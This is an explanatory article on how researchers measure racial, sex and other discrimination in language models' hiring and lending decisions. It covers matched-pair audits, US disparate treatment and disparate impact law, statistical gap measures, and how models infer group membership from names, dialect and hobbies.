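# Discriminatory outputs from language models asked for routine decisions about people

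## Decision requests about people and what makes an answer discriminatory

People now use language models for routine decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and which tenant to accept. A model's answer can depend on the person's race, sex, age, disability or membership of some other group, even when every fact relevant to the decision stays the same. Computer scientists, economists and lawyers study this as a form of discrimination, largely with methods that social scientists developed to study human employers and landlords.

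Suppose a recruiter gives a model an advertisement for a customer service job in Chicago and the profile of an applicant, Emily Walsh, who has a college degree and four years' experience in a shop. The recruiter asks for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to invite her to a phone interview. The recruiter then repeats the request, changing only the applicant's name, to Lakisha Washington. If the model returns "yes" for Emily Walsh and "no" for Lakisha Washington, the name accounts for the difference, provided that the model's output is not partly random, as it is by default for many models.

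Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models requests of this form. Their instructions told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer with a single word. Each request gave the firm, job title, location and date of a real US job posting, followed by an invented applicant's education and work history. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers and tested each model on 24,024 matched pairs of profiles, with a distinctively White name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other.

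A *decision request* is a prompt that asks a model to score, rank, approve, reject or otherwise judge a described person. Its *framing* is everything in the request except the facts about the person: the role given to the model, the form of answer, the context and the instructions. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An *identity cue* is a detail that reveals or suggests a protected attribute, such as the person's name, a stated label or the name of a college. Two versions of a request that differ only in the identity cue form a *matched pair*, and the *gap* is the difference in outcome between groups in matched requests.

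### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. When the request allows only a yes or a no, the decision depends on the probabilities the model assigns to those two words.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a language model to draft 70 decision questions for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), on matters from job offers and mortgages to parole and organ transplants. One question is whether a firm should offer a job to a 30-year-old accountant who has excellent references but little experience and would need a good deal of training. The researchers recorded the probability that Claude 2.0's next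 token would be "yes" as they varied the accountant's stated race, sex or age. To take invented figures, such a change might lower the probability from 80% to 70%, and "yes" would still be the likelier answer. The applicant's group can therefore affect the model's probabilities without changing the visible decision.

Developers build such a model in two stages. They first train it solely to predict the next token in an immense body of text, which produces a *base model*. Nothing in that training marks a request as something to answer. A base model given the recruiter's text may continue it with a verdict, but it may just as well add a second applicant's profile if that is what usually follows in similar documents. In *post-training*, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and conform to norms they have chosen. The assistants the public uses are post-trained models.

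Both pretraining and post-training can make a model's answer depend on a name. A base model learns from text that records who held which jobs and how other people wrote about them. Post-training counteracts some of what the model learns from that record. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider post-training essential for avoiding openly discriminatory output, but warn that it can introduce new biases that are hard to foresee. They also contrast language models with older screening software, which learns from people's past ratings of applicants and reproduces the patterns in them. A language model can rate an applicant from only a short description of the task, so an employer who suspects a skewed result has no file of past ratings to inspect for the cause.

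### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Much of this research takes its definitions from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise discriminating against people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover disability, and age for people 40 and over. Courts and agencies have recognised two forms of violation.

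*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, mention a 2019 case against an adult retail chain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, alleged disparate treatment after employees at two of the chain's shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales positions.

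*Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces worse outcomes for a protected group without sufficient justification. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs at its generating plant. The requirement did not mention race, but it disproportionately excluded Black workers. According to FindLaw, the Supreme Court found that the requirement was unrelated to job performance and therefore discriminatory, even without proof of intent. The doctrine is now in dispute. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution, though the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) that this opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private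 claims.

A gap in outcomes between the two applicants in matched pairs is evidence of disparate treatment. Both applicants have the same degree and work history, so if outcomes differ systematically with the race associated with the name, perceived race has influenced the decision. Kline and colleagues hold that an employer whose choice to contact an applicant depends on perceived race or sex has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. They add that a claimant can establish an initial case without explicit evidence of intent, since courts may infer a motive from the difference in treatment. This matters for software, which has no state of mind to examine. Kline and colleagues are less certain that statistics from such a test would be enough to win a lawsuit.

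One pair with different answers proves only that a name made a difference, not that the model systematically treats races differently, because its answer might also flip between two White names. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, gave the two twins different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named twin received a "yes" in 953 of these pairs, and only the Black-named twin did in 443. The evidence of racial treatment is this imbalance, which equals 2.12 percentage points of all pairs in favour of White names.

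Unequal selection rates among real applicants bear on disparate impact instead, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the applications of 801 people for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They gave GPT-3.5 each applicant's résumé and a transcript of the interview answers, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. When they counted only a score of 5 as selection, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants, though the estimates were imprecise. When they also counted a 4, White applicants did better than the other two groups, and the difference between the sexes almost vanished. With a cut-off of 3, all groups were selected at nearly equal rates. These rates cannot show whether the model was responding to group membership or to real differences in qualifications.

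The researchers made eight copies of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and changed the names, pronouns and titles to match. Because the applicant's real college might have hinted at race or sex, they replaced it in each copy with one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, chosen at random. They submitted the copies to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, in versions current in April 2024. The models scored the female copies moderately higher than the male ones, and generally scored the Black, Hispanic and Asian copies higher than the White ones, with smaller racial differences in Mistral's models. Differences in qualifications cannot explain this result, because every set of eight copies had the same work history and interview answers, and the choice of university did not depend on race or sex.

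A model can pass the matched-pair test and still produce a disparate impact. If software removes the name before the model receives the application, changing the name will have no effect, but the model may still respond to a *proxy*, a detail such as a neighbourhood that is correlated with a protected attribute without naming it. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the Texas applications, the groups' relative selection rates hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the redacted documents with considerable accuracy. They therefore regard the matched-pair test as conservative, because a clean result rules out an effect of the cue that the researcher changed but not a disparate impact that arises in other ways.

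Researchers count a gap in either direction as discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues call discrimination "positive" when the answers favour a group relative to a baseline person, a 60-year-old white man in their study, and "negative" when they disfavour it. They found both in Claude 2.0, which gave "yes" a higher probability for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and a lower one for people older than 60. Gao and colleagues also hold that a screening tool that systematically favours any one group violates equal treatment. The case of the male shop applicant rests on the same principle. People disagree about whether an advantage for a historically disadvantaged group is as objectionable as a disadvantage, and a figure for the gap is relevant to that dispute only if it includes the direction.

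### Unequal decisions, unlawful questions and discriminatory rules

The examples so far all concern unequal decisions, in which the model judges one described person differently than it would have judged an otherwise identical person. A single answer can't reveal this, because a rejection of Lakisha Washington may seem reasonable without the answer for her otherwise identical counterpart for comparison.

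An unlawful question or criterion is visible in the output itself, so a reader can detect it without a matched pair, even before anyone has applied. For example, a manager may ask a model for job interview questions and get one about the applicant's disabilities, which US federal law bars employers from asking before they make an offer. Or the manager may ask what to look for in a sales assistant and get a profile that specifies someone under 35. Recognizing the problem requires knowledge of the law, which a manager who asks a model for interview questions may not have.

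The output can also be a rule that uses a protected attribute. A programmer may ask a model for a short piece of code that ranks applicants, and the code may add points for one sex or subtract them above a certain age. The software then applies this rule, perhaps thousands of times, without using the model again, so a test that sends applicants' profiles to the model would miss the discrimination. Anyone who reads the code can see the attribute in it, though a proxy such as a postcode is easier to overlook.

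### Correspondence experiments and the human baseline

The matched pair comes from the *correspondence experiment*, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications and vary the details that suggest an applicant's group. It replaced an older design in which pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, interviewed for the same job and researchers compared how they fared. Critics objected that training could not make two people alike in every respect an employer might notice, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and could influence its outcome. Paper applications avoid both problems.

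*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés from invented applicants in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned the résumés distinctively White or distinctively African-American first names, which they had taken from Massachusetts birth records and tested in a street survey to check that people recognised them as such. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks associated with eight additional years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from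 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

Most employers in the experiment showed no difference between White and African-American applicants, mainly because 83% of the advertisements led to no callback for anyone. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the African-American ones. The overall human gap, like that of GPT-3.5-turbo, is therefore the net result of many decisions, some favouring one group and some the other.

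Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale from October 2019, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics. This is close to the earlier gap in percentage points, but the relative gap is much smaller (9% against 50%) because these employers contacted a much larger share of applicants.

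The experiment was also large enough for the economists to compare companies. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, firms treated men and women equally, but only because some clearly favoured men and others favoured women. Averaging a language model's answers over many occupations or kinds of decision can hide opposite gaps in the same way.

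These figures have limits as a human baseline. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the race a name suggested, and that people with racially distinctive names do not represent everyone of their race. Names may also suggest social class. Both teams looked for that effect and found little sign of it. Kline and colleagues, for instance, could not detect differences in contact rates between individual first names associated with the same race and sex.

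Researchers can submit the same text to a language model twice with one word changed, because a model that receives each request separately retains nothing from the previous one. In experiments on employers, researchers have to send different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences over thousands of applications, since an employer would notice two identical résumés under different names.

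Gao and colleagues modelled their requests on the experiment at the 108 companies so that they could compare the results. They describe GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap as larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points within employers. But the model's gap is practically equal to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result for employers. None of the thirteen newer models in the same tests, released between 2024 and 2026, showed a statistically significant gap in favour of White names.

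## How a gap between groups is measured

Researchers can compare GPT-3.5-turbo with human employers because both experiments recorded a yes or a no for each applicant. For a language model, they can also measure the probability it assigned to that answer, which they can't do for an employer. This gives them several measures to choose from, and their choice can determine which of two models looks more discriminatory.

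### The discrimination score

Much later work builds on the method of Tamkin and colleagues. They asked a language model to list decisions people might hand over to such a system, and kept 96 topics. For each topic, the model wrote a one-paragraph template that described a person, left blanks for age, race and gender, and ended in a yes-or-no question. The researchers read all 96 templates and discarded 26. They dropped any that mentioned children or students, because filling in the blanks could produce a 90-year-old child, and any in which "yes" was not clearly good for the person. In the remaining 70, a higher probability of "yes" always means better treatment. Human raters gave a sample of the finished questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

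Nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups make 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 prompts in all. A second set of prompts uses a name typical of a group instead of stating race and gender, but still gives the age as a number.

For every prompt they recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as Claude 2.0's next token. They divided the first by the sum of the two, which gives a probability p, and converted p to log odds:

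log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.50 corresponds to log odds of 0, and a probability of 0.73 to log odds of about 1. Unlike probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, log odds have no upper or lower limit.

The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of each attribute over all questions and how far each question departs from that average. The equation is y = Xβ + Zu + ε, where y is the log odds for each prompt, X contains the person's age, gender and race, and β contains the average effects of those attributes. Z identifies the question in each prompt, u contains each question's departures from the average, and ε is the remaining error. A visa question and a loan question can therefore differ in both their starting level and the size of the gap between groups.

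A group's *discrimination score* is its coefficient in this regression, which is the difference in log odds between that group and the baseline person, a 60-year-old white man. Because every template appears with every combination of attributes, a simpler method gave very similar scores. It takes the difference between the group's log odds and the baseline's in each template and averages those differences.

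A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.72. If the baseline person has a probability of 0.50, a person in the favoured group has 0.73. The same score raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.23, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. In the invented case of the accountant whose probability falls from 80% to 70%, the score is −0.54.

The results for Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. The model clearly favored women, non-binary people and non-white people when the prompt stated race and gender. When it had to infer them from a name, these advantages were much smaller, and the score for Black names was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A test that used only names would have missed most of this model's response to race.

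The regression adds up separate effects for race, gender and age, so it cannot detect a penalty that applies only to a group defined by a combination of them, such as older Black women.

### Callback gaps and discordant pairs

Gao and colleagues recorded only the visible answers. Their callback gap is the percentage of White-named applicants who received a "yes" minus the percentage of Black-named applicants who did, so a positive gap means that White-named applicants received a "yes" more often.

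In matched pairs, this figure depends entirely on the discordant pairs, in which the two applicants receive different answers. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant receives a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-named one does, and n the number of all pairs:

gap in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b is 953, c is 443 and n is 24,024, so the gap, (b − c)/n, is 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The other 22,628 pairs cancel out.

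McNemar's test asks whether chance could have produced the imbalance. If neither race had an advantage, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall on either side, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favour each race. The test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and almost never produces a value as high as 186.

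The statistic does not depend on the total number of pairs. Counts of 953 and 443 in a million pairs would still give 186, but the gap would be only 0.05 points. A tiny gap can therefore be highly significant, so readers need both the statistic and the size of the gap.

McNemar's test also treats the pairs as independent, but these were not quite independent because each of the 6,006 job postings supplied four pairs. The researchers therefore drew 2,000 new samples of whole postings from their data and recalculated the gap for each sample. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

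### Ratios of selection rates

Other measures divide one group's selection rate by that of a comparison group. The *log discrimination ratio* is the natural logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the rates are equal, positive when the first group's rate is higher, and negative when it is lower.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, estimated this ratio for 29 models. They showed each model two résumés at a time and asked it to choose one, 70,800 times per model. To separate the effects of qualifications and stated sex, race and disability, they used a regression that relates the log odds of choosing one applicant over the other to the differences between them in education, experience, skills, group and order of presentation. Because the model chooses exactly one applicant from each pair, the odds of choosing one over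 the other equal the ratio of their selection rates.

For women, the coefficient across the post-trained models was +0.119. Raising e to that power gives 1.13, which means these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Given two equal applicants, they would choose the woman about 53 times in 100 and the man 47 times. Wang and colleagues compare such figures with ratios from experiments on human employers. But employers in those experiments can call both applicants or neither, so the two percentages describe different kinds of choice.

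The *adverse impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a selection process that accepts 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the rule. An employer can still defend the process by showing that it is job-related.

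The rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose legal standing is weakening. After the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts, and National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026. New York City separately requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish such a ratio, though Gaebler and colleagues note that a poor result triggers no legal obligation.

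These measures can rank the same decisions differently. The table gives invented approval rates for two groups, A and B, with identical applications. Group B always has the lower rate. The last column treats each rate as the probability of a "yes" in every request.

| Decision | Group A | Group B | Gap, B minus A | Adverse impact ratio | Log discrimination ratio | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
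| Refund | 98% | 96% | −2 points | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.71 |
| Job interview | 50% | 45% | −5 points | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Scholarship | 5% | 3% | −2 points | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.53 |

The interview decision has the largest gap in percentage points, but only the scholarship decision fails the four-fifths rule. The refund decision has the largest difference in log odds, although its adverse impact ratio is close to 1. That ratio compares approval rates, which are 96% for group B and 98% for the other group, but group B is refused a refund twice as often, 4% of the time against 2%. The gap in percentage points shows how many people lose a favourable answer, which is usually what matters to applicants. Log odds are better for comparing how strongly a model responds to a cue across easy and hard decisions.

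### What can distort a measured gap

A gap near zero may mean only that the decision was too easy to reveal a difference. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) had five models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job, with the decision left to the model. Mistral-7B accepted 98% to 99% of every group when the prompt called the applicant "highly qualified", and about 0.3% of every group when it called the applicant "not qualified". But among "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 52.8% of those with White male names and 42.9% of those with White female names, a gap of 9.9 percentage points. Statisticians call the shrinking of gaps near 0% and 100% floor and ceiling effects. Researchers who have the model's probabilities can reduce the problem by using log odds, but those who have only its decisions need to include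 borderline applicants.

The wording of a template can matter as much as the applicant's strength. When An and colleagues left out the sentence about qualifications, the same model accepted slightly more White women (77.3%) than White men (76.5%). They combined four levels of qualification, 41 job descriptions and five phrasings into 820 templates, and the ranking of the groups changed from one subset to another. Tamkin and colleagues got steadier results when they rewrote their questions in other styles. Emotional language increased Claude 2.0's scores and a formal bulleted list reduced them, but their direction stayed the same.

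An error in an experiment can look like an effect of wording. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models from 2026 on hiring, lending and medical triage, and repeated part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with White names averaged 3.43. But the procedure that assigned the names had put Black names on weaker applications, which had already scored lower under the original wording. When the researchers reassigned the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

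When a study uses only a few names to signal each group, a researcher cannot separate a response to the group from a response to those particular names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each combination of race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran used only five per combination, but they repeated the analysis 40 times, leaving out one name each time, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Adding names does not help if names are a weak cue for the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, found that other cues for the same group can change the size and even the direction of a gap.

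Sometimes the two versions differ in more than the identity cue. Keita and colleagues gave male versions of a résumé words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. All five of their models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns. Where that change had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. The researchers also recalculated the salary gap under 48 combinations of analytical choices, to check that no single choice had produced it.

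Identical requests can produce different answers. Researchers usually set a model's temperature, the parameter that controls random variation, to zero. Gao and colleagues treat the answers at that setting as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that they are not, and report that two of the services they used added random variation that they could not switch off. Sending the same request twice shows how often the answer changes when the cue does not. Random changes affect both groups equally, so on average they do not create a gap, but they add discordant pairs and make a real gap harder to detect.

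The order of applicants can also matter when a model compares several at once. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four applicants, the first listed gained 0.11 places on average. This advantage was about twice the largest difference they measured between demographic groups, although the data were too imprecise to show which was really larger. Researchers can rotate or randomise the order so that each group appears equally often in each position.

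A study that makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even when no gap exists. Gao and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With fourteen models, the threshold for the racial gap fell from 0.05 to about 0.0036, and two models' gaps were no longer significant. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. About two would have looked significant by chance alone, but none was significant after their correction.

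A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. To check, the researchers planted artificial gaps of known size in their triage rankings. Their analysis recovered 96% of the largest planted gap and about three quarters of a gap half that size. It could not distinguish the two smallest gaps, a fifth and a tenth the size of the largest, from zero, so it could have missed real gaps that small. For hiring, the researchers collected more data and could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in the rankings. They could not set as tight a limit for lending or triage.

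Discarding a model's refusals can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model receives 1,000 identical applications from each of two groups. It approves 500 from the first group and rejects 500. From the second, it approves 450, rejects 450 and declines to judge the remaining 100. If the researcher discards the refusals, both groups have an approval rate of 50%. If the researcher counts every application, the second group's rate is 45%, five percentage points below the first's. The refusals matter because an applicant may be no better off with a refusal than with a rejection.

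Gao and colleagues discarded replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no". Wang and colleagues removed applicants without a high school diploma, because a model might take them for minors and decline to evaluate them. Excluding such cases is reasonable when the aim is to isolate a hiring preference, but a deployed system could also treat groups differently by giving some of them more unusable replies. Reporting the rate of unusable replies for each group is a better safeguard. An and colleagues checked 30 emails per group for each model and found no significant differences in how many were usable, though a sample this small would miss a modest difference.

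### Real applicants and matched copies

Adverse impact ratios are usually calculated from real applicants, and Gaebler and colleagues compared them with results from matched copies in their Texas data. The ratios changed direction with the cut-off score and were imprecise because some groups were small. Only about 80 of the 801 applicants were Hispanic, so a few different scores could change that group's ratio considerably. The matched copies gave each combination of race and sex 801 members, enough to detect moderate differences.

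To check that the changed details conveyed the intended race and sex to the models, the researchers asked the models to report both for each applicant. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group, though some weaker models refused or gave irrelevant replies. The researchers also considered whether GPT-3.5 might favour minority applicants because the Texas district was unusually diverse, but similar differences remained when they replaced it with a mostly White district in West Virginia.

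A later version of the study covered eleven models. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* calls its adverse impact ratios too imprecise for strong conclusions. In the matched copies, women and racial minorities again received slightly higher ratings, often by a few percentage points.

More applicants would make the ratios more precise, but neither ratios nor matched copies show how much of a real disparity comes from qualifications and how much from proxies.

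### Separating qualifications from proxies

For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) created 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. They took each person's age, sex, race, state and education from a US census survey and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. Men and women in the résumés therefore differ in education and experience roughly as they do in the workforce. The researchers then gave each résumé a first name typical of the person's sex and age and a surname typical of the person's race. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability.

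The *total effect* of sex is the average score if everyone were male minus the average score if everyone were female, when all the other details that depend on sex change with it. Yu and colleagues divide it into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The direct effect is how much the score would change if a person's sex changed but education, experience, name and state stayed as they would be for a woman. The indirect effect through qualifications comes from the change in education and experience that accompanies the change in sex, and the indirect effect through proxies comes from the change in name and state. No résumé shows the same person as both a man and a woman, so the researchers estimate these effects statistically. The size of each indirect effect can depend on whether qualifications or proxies change first, so they average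 the results from the two orders.

Splitting the total effect into direct and indirect parts can reveal effects that cancel each other out. Suppose men's longer experience adds two points to their average score, while the model's direct response to sex subtracts two. The total effect is zero, so an auditor who compared only average scores would find no gap.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 cases, each a combination of an occupation, a résumé format, a protected attribute (sex or race) and a model. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In six cases, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled each other out. In 53, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect. Six cases showed an effect only through qualifications, and another six only through proxies. They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé neither stated the person's sex or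 race nor included a photograph.

That last figure is hard to interpret because a model that reads only a résumé has to infer the person's sex from something in it, such as the first name, and the method also treats the first name as a proxy. The line between direct and proxy effects is therefore less clear than it is in the equation. The researchers have also not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias planted in a model, a test that Vohra and Ravikiran did run on their rankings.

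The division also depends on a legal judgement about each detail. Yu and colleagues class education as a legitimate qualification, but acknowledge that the classification may differ between jobs and jurisdictions. The diploma requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power* was unlawful because it had no demonstrated connection to the work. An auditor can call an effect through education permissible only after someone has shown that the job requires that education.

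## How a model learns which group a person belongs to

A model can respond to a person's race, sex or disability only through something in the request. The clearest identity cue is a stated label, such as "Black woman" in a description or a ticked box on a disclosure form. Pronouns and titles reveal gender almost as clearly, but not race, and names are less certain cues. Fainter cues remain even after an employer removes names and other direct identifiers from an application. They include languages, hobbies, colleges, awards, a neighbourhood, and the choice between two words for the same thing.

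### Different cues for the same group

Most experiments signal a group in one way, often with names, and assume the result shows how the model treats that group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. In these prompts, users ask for advice about a symptom, a starting salary or a legal problem, rather than for a decision about a person. Race and gender should be just as irrelevant to the advice as to such decisions.

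The researchers signalled the user's race and gender by stating them, giving a first name such as Tyrone, or placing an earlier conversation with a member of the group before the question. For race, they also rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. In a separate test, they asked each model to guess the user's race, with "Unknown" as an option. The table shows how often two of the models identified a user as Black when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

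| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The models that Gaebler and colleagues tested usually identified the intended group, but they were given a whole job application. A first name alone is a much weaker signal. The third model, OLMo 2 7B, recognised 65.1% of the stated labels and classified almost everyone else as White.

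Changing the type of cue altered the answers more than changing the group did. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. When the type of cue was the same, these shifts were almost identical for Black and White users, with a correlation of about 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66.

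The direction of the gap therefore depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, one cue produced more "yes" answers or higher salaries for Black users while another produced them for White users, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Gender gaps also reversed in eight combinations. A study with only one type of cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases, and on the direction of the gender gap in 22.6%. The majority is not necessarily right, since no cue gives the "true" response to a group.

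Part of the explanation is that models pick up some cues more often than others. Llama 3.1 answered "yes" on seeking medical care about 5 percentage points more often for users it inferred were Black than for users it inferred were White. Beyond the race the model inferred, the race a cue was meant to signal made almost no difference.

Cues to a person's group also carry other information. For example, OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, but its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did, so it must have been responding to the wording itself.

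A name can suggest social class as well as race, which is why the experiments on human employers checked for a class effect. It can also suggest age, because first names go in and out of fashion. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, made all their German applicants 40 years old and drew their first names from statistics for 1985. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, took Japanese names from a database of children born between 2008 and 2022 and put them on the résumés of experienced workers. Some names may also suggest citizenship. A Turkish name in Germany might lead a model to assume that an applicant needs a work permit, although many people with Turkish names are German citizens. A gap between German and Turkish names could partly reflect that assumption.

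Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately. Their advice also applies to older findings. Claude 2.0, for example, responded far more strongly to a stated race than to a name.

### Languages and hobbies on anonymised résumés

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do with the details that remain in a résumé after anonymisation. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a model write a résumé without a name for each. They then created different versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics for neighbours and building computers. One for a Malay woman lists Malay, the Red Crescent's youth branch, serving meals at youth programmes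 and cooking family recipes. They made five variations for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes, which gave 4,000 résumés in addition to the 100 originals.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models they asked to infer each applicant's group did so very accurately, with F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. An F1 score of 1 means that a model found every member of a group and never assigned anyone to it by mistake. Thirty-two volunteers in Singapore who saw the full section also recognised the cues, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

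Different details revealed ethnicity and gender. Given only the languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 or higher for ethnicity but 0.47 for gender, no better than with no added details. The gender score rose to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. No single hobby reliably identifies a person as a woman or a man, but several weak hints together are almost reliable.

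In one hiring test, each model compared a résumé containing the added section with the original and could declare a tie. In a second test, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese men came first most often in both tests, with an average rank among the eight groups of 1.32 in the comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring. Indian applicants ranked lowest in the comparisons, and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring.

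The gaps were moderate. When models gave no explanation for their choice, the best-placed and worst-placed groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points in how often they won a comparison, and by 6.3 points in how often they received the top score. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but the order of the groups was far more consistent across the 18 models than chance would predict.

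A robotics club might be an advantage for an engineer, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparisons with four models and changed only the line listing languages. The version with Mandarin won most often in all four. The gap between the most and least favored groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini. No job description required a particular language, but Mandarin could be useful in some of these jobs, so even this test does not completely separate ethnicity from skill. The researchers also deliberately chose stereotypical details, and present the gaps as a measure of the models' vulnerability, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

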